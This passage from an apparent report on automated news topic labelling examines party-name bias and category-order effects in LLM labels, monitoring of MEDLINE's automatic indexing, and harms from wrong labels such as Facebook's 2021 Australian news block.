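The name of the centre-right People's Party also made the models' labels more negative, though by less, whereas people had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers applied the earlier study's analysis to the models, the Greens' name made a positive label 45.6 points more likely, compared with 22 points for people. The 45.6 figure is much higher than the 13.9 in the table because this analysis adjusts for the content of each statement. The 13.9 figure is closer to an average over all the statements, many of which are too clear for a party name to change the label.

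This experiment tested judgements of tone rather than topic. Every statement was about immigration, whichever party's name it carried. A party's name is useful evidence of tone much more often than of a story's topic. For example, "take care of the situation with the immigrants" probably means different things coming from the Greens and from the Freedom Party.

The published version, *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), adds that telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. Neutral labels were the most likely to change. When the Social Democrats' name appeared, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, whereas people changed similar shares in each direction. The models showed no systematic difference between parties on 200 statements about less divisive subjects. An operator testing topic labels should therefore use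 contested subjects and borderline stories, where bias is most likely to appear.

Later experiments found similar effects in tasks that did not involve choosing a topic. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), an open OpenAI model playing Spanish voters responded less favourably to the same post when it carried the name of a rival party's leader. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when they were attributed to "a person from China". In the most extreme case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to zero.

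Muki and Owolabi's test is closer to topic labelling, because their models had to choose a category of event. They replaced actors in the descriptions, for example changing "Police" to "Unidentified Armed Group", and added phrases that made an actor seem less legitimate. Such phrases changed up to 66.7% of the labels for Cameroon and 34.2% for Nigeria, even though they had selected the events for being unambiguous. The labels from the two fine-tuned classifiers hardly changed. The general-purpose models were small, with three to seven billion parameters. An aggregator that uses a much larger model could expect smaller effects, but would have to measure them.

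Sobhy hid named entities, such as people and organisations, in French headlines and found that this changed between 5.3% and 11.4% of a fine-tuned classifier's labels. Hiding the single most influential word had larger effects, changing 31.6% of the labels for rhetorical questions. Sobhy reasonably concludes that the classifier had not simply memorised names. Even so, changing one label in ten or twenty would matter if most of the changes moved stories about one party to the same page.

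Replacing names can also reduce bias. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) cites an experiment in which using fictitious politicians' names made judgements of tone less biased. For topics, an operator could replace party names with "a party" before labelling. Replacing every name would remove information the model needs, since "Rangers" may be the only sign that a headline is about football.

### Reordering the category list

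The order of the categories in a prompt should not affect the labels. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes a test of this that needs no reference labels, which makes it the cheapest of the three:

1. Label a few hundred stories with the usual prompt, then run the same prompt again to measure random variation.
2. Reverse the list, keeping each definition with its category, and label the stories again.
3. Repeat with several random orders.
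4. Match the answers by category name, since the numbers may have moved, and count the stories whose label changed.
5. Check whether categories gain stories when they move to the top or bottom of the list.

Reversing the list once is not enough to detect unstable answers reliably. Khan and L found that, on questions with 12 options, testing two random orders revealed only 48% of the unstable answers found with six orders, and testing four revealed 82%. Testing 24 orders instead of six raised the share of answers found to be unstable from 26.7% to 35.2%.

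Published results differ greatly. Khan and L tested Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model from April 2026, on support tickets, sentiment and hardware faults, with three to five options. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had ten recent LLMs rate sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 to 5, then reversed the scale. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) reversed the list of categories that four models used to classify political events, once with short definitions and once with fuller ones.

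| Source | Task | Model | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and L | Tickets, sentiment, hardware faults | Gemma 4 31B | 0% to 2.4% |
| Khan and L | 951 questions in English and other languages | Laya | 25.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Five-point sentiment | Ten LLMs | 8.5% to 19.5% |
| *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* | Political events, fuller definitions | Four LLMs | 21.2% |
| *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* | Political events, short definitions | Four LLMs | 25.5% |

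Gemma 4 changed three of its 246 answers, but the questions were unusually clear. An LLM wrote them, and Khan and L kept only those it labelled the same way in a separate check. This removed many of the ambiguous questions, where order is most likely to matter.

The film-review test probably overstates the problem for news topics, which have no natural order. Reversing the scale made 5 mean "very negative", and a model used to 5 being the best score could easily choose the wrong number. Random variation also explains some of the changes. In a second experiment that allowed the models some randomness, GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its answers when Wang and colleagues repeated the same prompt and 10% when they reversed the scale. For four of the ten models, the effect of reversing the scale was not clearly larger than the random variation.

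Labelling political events is the closest of these tasks to labelling news topics, because the models choose from a list of categories with written definitions. Reversing the order of the list that had fuller definitions changed more than a fifth of the labels, but accuracy only rose from 61.9% to 62.5%. About as many labels must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect of order.

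Older models could be much more sensitive to the order of the options. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When they moved the correct answers to the positions it chose least often, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%, so at least 13.7% of its answers must have changed. This test was deliberately close to a worst case and Gemma 4's was close to a best case, so comparing them does not show how much models have improved. The results from 2026 suggest that the clarity of the task matters at least as much as the age of the model. An aggregator with 17 overlapping topics should expect more changes than Gemma 4 made on support tickets.

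If an operator finds an order effect, the simplest response is to put the categories in a random order for each story. Individual labels may still be wrong, but the errors no longer favour whichever category comes first. Voting over several orders takes more computation and may add little. For Laya, it quadrupled the computation and raised accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7%.

Operators who train their own classifier have better options. Fine-tuning Laya on examples with shuffled options reduced the share of unstable answers from 25.8% to 7.2%, while fine-tuning on the same examples in a fixed order reduced it to 11.4%. Maheshwari and Raina gave their news classifier no information about label positions, so the order of the labels cannot affect the result. It reached 94.6% accuracy on BBC articles, compared with 97.9% for a fine-tuned Llama model without this protection. Operators may therefore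 have to accept slightly lower accuracy to guarantee that label order has no effect.

Unstable labels are also useful for finding errors. Laya answered 42% of questions correctly when its answer changed with the order, and 79% when it didn't. An aggregator could send stories with unstable labels to an editor first.

### What carries over to news topics

The FrenchNews-7 tests provide direct evidence that errors in news topic labelling can lean towards a category. The fine-tuned classifier overused the catch-all label Société and missed nearly half of the articles from Économie. Its accuracy also differed between outlets, but this is weaker evidence of bias because the outlets publish different mixes of sections and their own editors chose the reference labels.

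The effects of party names and named sources on topic labels are inferred from judgements of tone and agreement. They are probably smaller for topics, since a name is unlikely to change the label of most stories about a football match or an earthquake. Stories that fit two categories, such as the court ruling on the steelworks, are most at risk. The effect of list order is also an inference, but the event-coding results make it a fairly strong one.

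*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that zero-shot models exaggerated the link between a political news article's tone towards a topic and its perceived ideology, and that fine-tuning on human labels reduced this. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used several LLMs to label Russian economic news and test whether the coverage linked officials more to good news than to bad. Different models led to opposite conclusions. Both results are a reason to test each model separately, because switching models may reverse a bias instead of removing it.

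### Migrants as a policy story or a crime story

An accurate label can also put a group's stories in an unflattering category. In the study of French headlines, Sobhy labelled each headline by story form, which is the kind of event or action it reports, such as policy, crime, conflict or elections. La Croix reported plans for stricter checks on marriages of foreigners without legal status, and the JDD reported that four people had been charged and jailed after a migrant boat sank in the Channel. The topic of both headlines is immigration, but the story form is policy for the first and crime for the second.

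Sobhy's classifier gave the crime label to 42.4% of the 9,606 headlines that mentioned migrants. For comparison, crime made up 7.5% of the 10,000 headlines used to train and test it, although that set gave the outlets equal weight and is only a rough guide to French news.

Much of this difference may reflect what the outlets chose to publish. If they mostly cover migrants through arrests and trials, crime is the correct label, and changing it would misrepresent the coverage. The classifier marked 82.1% of headlines from Fdesouche, a far-right aggregator, as reporting conflict, crime, scandal or something similarly negative, compared with 4.6% from the regional newspaper Ouest-France. An aggregator that added Fdesouche to its sources could put many more stories about migrants on its crime page without mislabelling any of them.

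If a headline reports a policy and the model labels it crime because migrants are involved, the label is wrong. To test for this error, an evaluator could collect headlines that people agree are about policy and compare the model's labels for those that mention migrants with its labels for those that do not. If the model labelled 20 of 200 headlines as crime in the first group and 6 of 200 in the second, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The evaluator could then change "foreigners" to "students" in the headline about marriages and check that the label remains policy.

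Swapping the group's name would not detect bias that could come from the rest of the headline's wording. Sobhy found charged wording, such as threats, blame or loaded terms, in 58.4% of headlines that mentioned migrants and 34.6% of all headlines. A model that treats alarming words as a sign of crime would make more errors on stories about migrants even if the word "migrants" had no effect on its labels. Adding a version of each headline that states the same facts in neutral words would reveal this.

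Sobhy's data cannot show how much of the 42.4% is error. The classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.73 for story form, and the three LLMs that supplied most of its training labels all agreed on only 55.7% of the headlines. If all three tended to mislabel headlines that mentioned migrants as crime stories, the classifier would have learned to do the same, and a test against their labels would count those errors as correct. The LLMs did lean towards labelling wording as threatening. Two people independently labelled 499 of the headlines, and the LLMs' combined labels marked threatening wording about twice as often as theirs did. Checking the crime labels would require human labels for a sample of headlines about migrants.

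Even with a perfect model, the aggregator would have to choose a taxonomy. If it stores topic and story form separately, both French stories can appear on an immigration page, and readers can see which ones are about crime. If it has a single list with politics and crime but no immigration category, the two stories go to different pages, and someone who follows only politics won't see the one about the shipwreck.

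## Monitoring automated labels in daily use at MEDLINE

A test of accuracy or bias describes a labelling system at one moment, but both the system and the articles it labels change in daily use. MEDLINE, the medical database in which human indexers often chose different headings for the same article, is a good place to study this. The US National Library of Medicine, which maintains it, has moved from human to automatic indexing in publicly announced stages since 2002. The database gained 1.28 million records in 2023 (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*). Since 2018, each record has shown whether a person or a program chose its subject headings, and librarians elsewhere have used this information to look for mistakes.

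### From suggestions to automatic labels

*Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 64 publications about the MTI and its successors. The library gave its indexers the program in 2002 to suggest headings, which they could accept or ignore. In 2011 the program began indexing 14 journals itself, with people correcting the results, and by 2015 it did this for 51. A fully automatic version, MTIA, began indexing a few journals in 2019 and took over all MEDLINE journals in April 2022.

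The library automated indexing because human indexers could not keep up. Its backlog had peaked at over 850,000 articles, according to the National Library of Medicine (2024). In the 2021 financial year, human indexing took 145 days on average, while software usually finishes within a day.

MTIA mostly matched words against a dictionary of headings, synonyms and trigger phrases, then applied hundreds of handwritten rules. The word "patients", for example, triggered the heading "Humans", except in veterinary journals. In April 2024 the library replaced MTIA with MTIX, a neural network trained on millions of articles published between 2007 and 2022. MTIX estimates how likely each heading is to fit an article. Neither system had access to the full text, which human indexers had used.

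The library reduced human review as automation spread. *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2021) describes how people at first scanned every record that MTIA had indexed, but later concentrated on particular subjects such as genes and proteins. Under MTIX, they review about a third of the records, giving priority to the subjects and kinds of study that matter most to users, including clinical trials, and checking some records at random.

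### How much accuracy improved

Giustini and colleagues report that the indexer's F-score (the same measure as F1) rose from 0.38 in 2007 to 0.74 in 2024. The indexer did improve, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The 2024 test used articles published from 2017 onwards, so the 2007 system must have been tested on different ones. The earlier program also suggested headings for people to sort through, so a wrong heading did less harm.

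The library's tests of MTIA and MTIX on the same articles allow a better comparison. The precision and recall figures below come from a presentation that used about 32,000 articles, and the F1 scores come from NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024), which used about 40,000.

| | MTIA | MTIX |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all headings | 74% | 76% |
| Recall, all headings | 49% | 72% |
| F1, all headings | 58% | 74% |
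| F1, checktags (such as species and sex) | 62% | 87% |
| F1, publication types (such as clinical trial) | 67% | 88% |

Almost all the improvement was in recall. The library had tuned MTIA to leave out doubtful headings, so MTIA missed half of the headings that human indexers had chosen.

Whether 88% is good enough depends on the use. Researchers who review all the evidence on a treatment need every relevant trial. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* describes the library's labels as neither complete nor reliable enough for this, so review teams still screen thousands of abstracts by hand.

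These scores treat the original human indexing as correct. To see how much this mattered, the library asked indexers to examine the differences between MTIX's headings and the original ones on 185 articles. They judged almost two thirds of MTIX's extra headings to be as good as the original ones or better, and only 12% to be plainly wrong. Most of the headings MTIX missed were real omissions. Counting the equivalent and better headings as correct raised precision from 72% to 88%, but recall only from 67% to 69%.

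This check could only raise the scores, because the indexers reviewed only the headings on which MTIX and the original indexing disagreed. A heading that both had wrongly chosen still counted as correct. The indexers also worked for the organisation that was about to introduce MTIX, and they knew they were judging its errors. The result is good evidence that the raw score underestimates MTIX's precision, but weaker evidence of its true precision.

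### Missing subjects

Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, four librarians in Canada, tested MTIA without using the original headings as a standard. They drew 50 automatically indexed records from each of 20 days in February and March 2023, leaving out any that a person had reviewed. Two librarians read each title and abstract and listed the main concepts before seeing MTIA's headings. They excluded 287 records that were uninformative or outside clinical health, leaving 711.

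| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Headings covered the main concepts | 377 | 53.0% |
| At least one deficiency | 334 | 47.0% |
| – a significant concept was missing | 307 | 43.2% |
| – a heading was too general | 68 | 9.6% |
| – a qualifier was attached to the wrong heading | 17 | 2.4% |

Some records had more than one deficiency. An article about a teaching video for children with chronic urticaria, or hives, had no heading for education. It also had the incorrect heading "Copper", probably because its abstract abbreviated "chronic urticaria" to "CU", the chemical symbol for copper.

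The 47% is a share of records, and the share of missing concepts was probably much lower. If an article has four main concepts and a program has an 85% chance of covering each, it will cover all four only 52% of the time. A news system that gives each story one label can make at most one labelling error per story.

The study also cannot show whether automation made indexing worse, because Amar-Zifkin and colleagues did not assess human indexing in the same way, and human indexers might have left out some of the same concepts. The librarians were not trained indexers, and they did not first agree on each article's main concepts. The National Library of Medicine has since replaced the system they tested. In *Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine’s Medical Text Indexer*, Amar-Zifkin and Landry (2026) announced a repeat of the study on MTIX in which the screeners will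 agree on the concepts first, but they had no results yet.

MTIA gave the heading "Infant, Newborn" to an article about undernourished older people in Ethiopia. It partly relied on the headings of similar records, and MEDLINE had 275 articles on undernutrition in Ethiopia that concerned infants and only 26 that concerned older adults. In any system that learns from its own archive, such an error can influence how the next article is labelled. The library avoided this with MTIX by training it only on records that people had indexed. But people no longer index large numbers of articles, so the supply of new training examples has nearly stopped.

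The shortage is a particular problem for new headings, because MTIX needs many examples to learn a heading. The library therefore said in 2024 that it would handle new ones by matching words, much as MTIA did. *Trends in use of the new MeSH term "overdiagnosis"* (Gram, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 26.8% error rate for that heading, shows how hard a new category can be to apply. Its records come from 2020 to 2024, a period that spans human indexing, MTIA and MTIX. The heading was still more useful than a word search, because about half of the articles that used the word but lacked the heading were not about overdiagnosis in the official sense.

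### Apples that were not fruit

Wilson (2025), in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, looked for the opposite error, a heading that should not be there. Wilson checked all 1,705 records that software had given the heading for the apple genus, *Malus*, and found that 135 were not about apples. This is the source of the 8% error rate for *Malus*. Eighty of the 135 records used "apple" figuratively, as in "bad apples" or "apple-shaped" bodies. Another 50 contained the word in a name or technical term, including 23 that mentioned the company Apple. Four used an acronym, and one referred to Isaac Newton.

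Errors were much more common in records for older articles. Of the records for articles published between 2015 and 2019, 35 of 63 were wrong, compared with 94 of 1,475 for 2020 to 2024. The kind of article probably explains much of this difference. Before 2019, the library used automatic indexing mainly on comments, which often contain metaphors, and on batches from the backlog. News has a similar mixture of article types, so an aggregator that adds opinion columns may lose precision even though its model has not changed.

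MTIX had indexed 82 of the 1,705 records, all correctly. At MTIA's recent error rate of about 5%, it would have had less than a 2% chance of getting all 82 right. The improvement is therefore probably real, although MTIX's true error rate for this heading could still be nearly 4%. Wilson's data show that none of the 135 errors came from MTIX, although Giustini and colleagues attribute them to it.

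A wrong heading does the most damage when it replaces the right one. Wilson found that an editorial in *Nature Cancer* called "Tackling Metastasis" had the headings "Football" and "Athletic Performance" and none for cancer. The editorial would therefore appear in searches for articles on football but be missed by anyone relying on cancer headings.

### Human trials that a search filter removed

Many researchers use headings to exclude articles as well as to find them. A common filter for medical reviews removes every article that has an animal heading but lacks the heading "Humans". If software leaves out "Humans", the filter can remove a trial on people without the researcher knowing.

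Askin, Ostapyk and Epp ran a standard search for randomised trials published in 2021 and 2022, then read the records that its filter had removed (*Filtering failure*, 2025). They later repeated the test on records that MTIX indexed between May and December 2024 (*Still a filtering failure?*, 2026). An earlier poster on the repeat test, also titled *Still a filtering failure?* (Ostapyk and Epp, 2025), adds that none of the human studies lost under MTIX was clinical.

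| How the records were indexed | Records removed | Human studies among them | Clinical randomised trials on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.4%) |
| Software, then human review | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.2%) |
| People only | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| MTIX | 2,285 | 25 (1.1%) | 0 |

The filter removed clinical trials nearly seven times as often under MTIA indexing as under human indexing. In 32 of the 205 cases, the abstract mentioned earlier research on animals, which MTIA probably mistook for the study's subject. A few abstracts used an animal word only in passing, as in an instruction to "click a mouse".

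The percentages are shares of the records that the filter removed. They do not measure the share of all human trials a researcher would lose, because Askin and colleagues did not count the trials that the filter kept. They warn that the filter could remove one human trial for every 100 automatically indexed records in a search. However, their data show one for every 73 records removed, and a search would usually return many more records than the filter removes. The library had also chosen which journals to automate and which records to review, so some of the differences may come from the articles themselves. MTIX's apparent lead over people may also come partly from the articles, since the two groups are from different years.

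Replacing MTIA did not correct the records it had already indexed. Askin and colleagues found that staff had corrected some of the faulty records, but others were still wrong years later. Hundreds of medical reviews used the standard search while MTIA was in service, and nobody knows how many trials they missed. The library has considered using MTIX to relabel old records on a limited scale. Relabelling would help future searches but make earlier ones harder to reproduce.

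### A monitoring routine

MEDLINE's experience suggests that an aggregator should first record how each label was produced. MEDLINE's records distinguish automatic indexing from automatic indexing with human review, which made the comparison by Askin and colleagues possible. The records do not include the program's name, so Wilson had to separate MTIX's records from MTIA's by date. An aggregator should store the model, prompt and taxonomy version with every label. When it corrects a label, it should keep the old one and the date of the change.

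Counting labels is the easiest way to look for drift, because it needs no human judgement. A user told the National Library of Medicine that headings such as "United Kingdom" and "Sensitivity and Specificity" had become much rarer after the switch to automatic indexing. In the library's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024), staff replied that they knew of the changes but had not formally analysed them. Askin and colleagues cite a similar sharp drop in "adult", "female" and "male" under MTIA, and a study that found no MTIA record with the heading "intersex persons", although around 100 should have had it.

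An aggregator can plot each category's daily share of stories and look for jumps on the day of a system change. A jump on any other day is harder to interpret, since a war or an election also changes the counts. To distinguish system changes from changes in the news, the operator can have the live system relabel the same 200 old stories every week. If four labels usually differ from the week before and 20 suddenly do, the model or its settings have probably changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model without notice.

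Neither check shows whether the labels are right. To find out, people have to label a random sample of new stories, spread over several days as in the study by Amar-Zifkin and colleagues. Suppose labels are normally 90% accurate and an operator wants to notice a fall to 85%.

| Stories checked | Raise an alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one week) | 16 errors | 4% | 43% |
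| 400 (four weeks) | 52 errors | 3% | 88% |

A single week's sample would miss the fall more than half the time, but it would almost certainly reveal a drop to 75%. The operator can use weekly figures to catch sudden failures and four-week totals to catch gradual ones.

Setting alarm thresholds in advance matters because a gradual decline is easy to explain away. The library has no such thresholds. Its staff said they did not expect performance to decline and that they concentrated on checking each new version before release. This is reasonable for a program that the library controls and uses on scientific abstracts, but it would be risky for an aggregator that rents a model from another company and labels news about unforeseen events.

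Subjects where mistakes matter most need a separate review. The library's curators check every record labelled as a clinical trial or systematic review, as well as all records with headings that MTIA was known to assign wrongly because of metaphors. This review finds wrongly applied labels, but it cannot find a trial that never received the label. An aggregator that checks every story labelled "election" should therefore also check some stories that mention voting but have another label.

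The operator should repeat all tests, including those for individual categories and groups, after any change of model, prompt or taxonomy. Before the switch, the library compared MTIA and MTIX by category as well as on average. Outside researchers also need to repeat their tests, because the 4.2% from the first filter study applies to a program that the library has retired.

### Where news differs

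The library can index an article within a day and finish reviewing it up to two weeks later, because researchers will still be searching for it decades from now. A news story may lose most of its readers within hours, so a correction two weeks later improves the archive but helps few of those readers. Any human review of push alerts has to happen before they are sent.

Reviewing a third of the stories would also be impossible at a large aggregator. MEDLINE added about 912,000 records in 2024, or 2,500 a day, whereas SmartNews delivers 400,000 articles a day. Checking a third of those at one minute each would take nearly 280 people working eight-hour days. Labelling each group of matching articles once would reduce the work, but most services would still have to limit review to alerts, prominent stories and a random sample.

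News taxonomies are far smaller than MEDLINE's, which makes some of MEDLINE's problems less serious for news aggregators. MTIX assigns around 13 headings per article from a list of tens of thousands, and if one is missing, a search can often find the article through another. A system with 17 topics can make fewer kinds of error, but if it allows only one label per story, it assigns a wrong topic whenever it misses the right one. An aggregator that uses zero-shot labelling avoids the library's difficulty with new headings, but one that uses a fine-tuned classifier does not.

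MTIX's overall score may also be a poor guide to how well AI labels news. According to the library, MTIX does better on organisms, chemicals and diseases than on psychology, sociology and policy, where human indexers were less consistent and so the training examples conflicted. News topics such as politics, society and the economy are more like the second group.

MEDLINE differs most from news aggregation in having a single authority. The library writes the definitions, assigns the headings, accepts error reports from the public and corrects the records that everyone searches. In news, a publisher may file a story under one section while two aggregators give it different topics, and a correction by one does not reach the others. Outsiders can retrieve every automatically indexed MEDLINE record with a single search term, but auditors of a news service usually have to collect the labels themselves.

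## Tracing the harm a wrong label does to readers and publishers

The harm from a wrong label depends on what a service does with it. On a little-read topic page, a mistake may cost almost nothing. If the same mistake triggers a block, it can cut people off from their health department. Anyone trying to trace the harm can work through four steps:

1. Identify the wrong label and the one the story should have had.
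2. Find the automatic action that followed, such as an alert, a lower ranking or a block, and whether a language model, a simpler classifier or a keyword rule made the decision.
3. Estimate what readers, publishers and advertisers each lost, compared with what would have happened under the correct label.
4. Check whether any of them could see the label and get it changed in time.

The comparison in step 3 matters because correct labels can also do harm. If a platform blocks all news, a newspaper loses readers even though the label "news" is right, and a more accurate classifier would not prevent that loss.

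It also helps to separate missed labels from false ones, because different people notice them.

| | Missed label | False label |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | People who follow the topic don't get the story | The story reaches the wrong readers, or triggers a restriction |
| Who may notice | Almost nobody, since readers cannot see what is absent | Readers who see a misplaced story, or a publisher whose page is blocked |

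When a service allows only one label per story, a single mistake usually keeps the story out of the right topic and puts it in a wrong one. Suppose an aggregator labels the steelworks ruling "economy" instead of "environment". With the right label, it would have alerted 20,000 environment followers, and 4% of them, or 800 people, would have opened the alert. Instead, it alerts 60,000 economy followers, and 2% of them, or 1,200, open it. The publisher gains 400 visits and has no reason to complain. The 800 environment readers miss the alert, although some will find the story another way. Because a wrong label can increase a publisher's traffic, a fall in traffic is an unreliable sign of one.

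### Two towns called Enfield

Sometimes a story is labelled with the wrong place. London News North, one of a group of AI-generated local news sites, ran a story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for older people. The story appeared to come from Greenwich Time, a Connecticut daily, and to be about Enfield, Connecticut, rather than the borough in north London. Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites*, relayed the finding from the trade publication Press Gazette.

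The story's topic could have been labelled correctly even if the place was wrong, which is another reason to store place and subject separately. The sites use AI to produce their articles, but the mistake could have come from either a language model or something simpler, such as a rule that matches names against a list of London boroughs.

A Londoner looking for a retirement flat might have wasted time on the story, but Tameez gives no figures for readers misled or visits lost. Any loss to Greenwich Time would come mainly from the copying. A correctly placed copy on a Connecticut site might have harmed the newspaper more, because it would have competed for the same readers.

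Matching place names is still useful because it lets a service deliver local stories without an editor in every town. An aggregator can prevent most such confusion by checking the place against the publisher's location. A Connecticut newspaper that mentions Enfield without further explanation almost certainly means the one in Connecticut.

### Facebook's news block in Australia

The clearest documented harm from false labels occurred in February 2021, when Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing any news on its service. Facebook was responding to a proposed law, then before Australia's parliament, that would make it and Google pay publishers for news. In the company's announcement, *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia*, Easton (2021) said Facebook would use "a combination of technologies" to restrict news and would review anything it removed inadvertently.

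iTnews (2021) reported that the block also emptied the pages of the Bureau of Meteorology, three state and territory health departments, and Western Australia's fire and emergency services department. Cancer charities lost their pages too. According to The Conversation (2022), the block caught thousands of non-news pages while health departments were using theirs to publish information about COVID-19 and vaccines.

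According to internal documents that whistleblowers later released, Facebook chose what to block by treating a whole web domain as news if at least 60% of the domain's content shared on Facebook was classified as news. It did not use its existing index of news pages. Some program must have classified the individual items first, but the published accounts do not identify it. Facebook then applied the 60% threshold and lists of exemptions. One exemption covered addresses ending in ".gov", which American government bodies use, but not the Australian ".gov.au".

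A threshold of this kind produces false and missed labels even if every item is classified correctly. If people share 1,000 items from a domain and 600 are news, the rule blocks the other 400 as well. If 590 are news, it blocks none of the 590.

Facebook knew that the rule would catch too much. A product manager wrote that the policy and legal team's guidance was to "be over-inclusive and refine as we get more information". The company thus chose high recall over precision. Facebook argued that the proposed law was extremely broad and contained a clause against avoidance, so leaving some news visible might have brought the company under the law. The Conversation, which had asked Facebook for payment under the law, replies that it defined news reasonably narrowly. The bill had also passed only the lower house when the block began, which weakens the case for blocking first and checking later.

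The whistleblowers alleged that Facebook caused the disruption deliberately to influence the law. Meta, Facebook's parent company, denies this and says it intended to exempt government pages but a technical error prevented it. The Wall Street Journal's reporting supports part of Meta's account. Its sources said that some exemption lists malfunctioned at launch, while others covered too few pages. However, the documents show that Facebook ignored an employee's proposal to find and restore all the affected pages. A trial run that listed the pages without blocking them would probably have exposed the problem, whatever the motive.

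Analytics companies measured what news publishers lost.

| Measure | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's share of Australians' visits to Australian publishers | From over 10% to under 2% within hours | Chartbeat's *When Australian media went dark on Facebook* |
| Australians' total visits to Australian news sites | Down about 13% | Axios' *News traffic in Australia drops after Facebook link-sharing ban* (2021), from Chartbeat data |
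| Sessions on current events and global news | Down 16% | Pash (2021), in *Consumers are acting differently to the Facebook Australian news block*, from Nielsen data |

The first two figures suggest that few readers went to the news sites by another route. If Facebook had supplied about 15% of visits and nearly all of these disappeared, a fall of about 13% in total visits would mean that other visits stayed about the same. The figures cover a few days at most, so ordinary changes in the news could account for part of the fall.

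But these losses came from correct labels, and none of the figures measures how many people missed a fire warning or vaccine information because of a false one. Such harm is plausible, but people who knew where else to look could use the agencies' websites or Twitter, so the number who missed something important may have been much smaller than the number who follow the pages.

The false labels were at least easy to notice, because whole pages went blank. Sport Australia (2021), a government agency, told sports bodies affected by the block that they should have received a notice with a way to appeal, and that Facebook had begun restoring pages that afternoon. Facebook agreed to restore news too, less than a week after the block began, once the government had promised changes to the law.

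Meta's later block in Canada, which began in August 2023, lasted much longer. It was also a response to a law on payments for news. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) reports that engagement with Facebook pages fell by about 64% for national news outlets and 85% for local ones. Nearly half of the local outlets stopped posting within four months, which probably explains part of the local decline. Here too the labels were mostly right, and the policy caused the harm. Some users got around the block by posting screenshots of articles, which drew about as much engagement as news links had before. A system meant to remove all news should have labelled these screenshots as news too.

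### Withholding advertisements from news

Advertisers can also restrict stories by subject. An advertising tool checks each page for listed keywords or assigns it a topic label, and withholds an advertiser's bid if the page covers a subject the advertiser has excluded. The story stays online, but fewer advertisers compete to appear beside it.

There is a good case for such tools. Readers of a report on a plane crash may find an airline's advertisement distasteful, so a missed label harms the airline, which has no obligation to pay for the space. Because false labels mainly harm the publisher, an advertiser that can buy space elsewhere has little reason to worry about them. As in Australia, the party that sets the rule loses little when the rule catches too much.

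Keyword rules are especially prone to false labels because they ignore context. A rule that excludes "crash" will withhold advertisements from reports of a stock market crash, and one that excludes "shot" will withhold them from football reports. A language model can usually tell these meanings apart, but it will still have trouble with stories that fit two categories. Better labelling also doesn't help a publisher whose advertisers avoid all war coverage, because a correctly labelled war report will still go without their advertisements.

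A publisher usually loses less than the value of the withheld advertisements, because another advertiser takes the space. Suppose a story gets 100,000 views and would earn €8 per thousand, or €800. Wrongly labelling it as crime excludes advertisers who would have paid €200 of that. If others fill the space for €80, the publisher loses €120. The excluded advertisers may also spend their €200 on another story, perhaps one from the same publisher. Some of the money then moves from hard news to sport and lifestyle rather than leaving journalism.

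To measure the harm from wrong labels, a publisher would need to know which label each story received and what the excluded advertisers would have bid. Its accounts show only that some stories earn less per view than others, and stories on unpleasant subjects may earn less for reasons unrelated to their labels. A fairer test would switch off the exclusion for a random half of a mislabelled story's page views and compare the revenue from each half. Without this data, a loss from false labels is plausible, but publishers can only guess how large it is.

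### Limits on political content

People in Australia could see at once that a page had gone, but lower ranking is much harder to notice. Facebook began testing limits on political posts in February 2021. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), two of its product directors, explained in *Political Content in Feeds* that users often said they did not want politics to take over their feeds. The tests exempted official government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities, the same kinds of page that the Australian block caught a week later.

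Facebook then gave less weight to comments and shares when ranking political posts, and applied this change worldwide in July 2022. In February 2024, Instagram and Threads, which Meta also owns, stopped recommending political content from accounts users did not follow, unless those users changed a setting.

All of this depended on a very broadly defined topic label. The Markup's *Instagram Creators* (2024) found the fullest definition on the settings screen, where political content included "social topics that affect a group of people and/or society at large". The steelworks ruling would qualify, as would most reports on schools or hospitals. A definition this broad makes it hard to prove that any label is false.

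Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, reported that the first tests would rely on an algorithm to detect political posts, but Meta did not specify in its announcements what kind of model it was. By April 2023, Facebook was also using the comments under a post to help decide whether it was political. Facebook could therefore have labelled a report on a flood as political because of an argument in the comments, which the publisher could neither predict nor prevent.

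On Instagram, a label could also affect a whole account. According to TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, an account that posted political content could become ineligible for recommendation, although its followers would still see its posts. Only people with professional accounts could check whether their account was affected. They could then edit or delete the posts, ask for a review, or, in the words of a Meta statement to Axios quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, "stop posting this kind of content for a period of time". The last option would change what publishers cover as well as who sees it.

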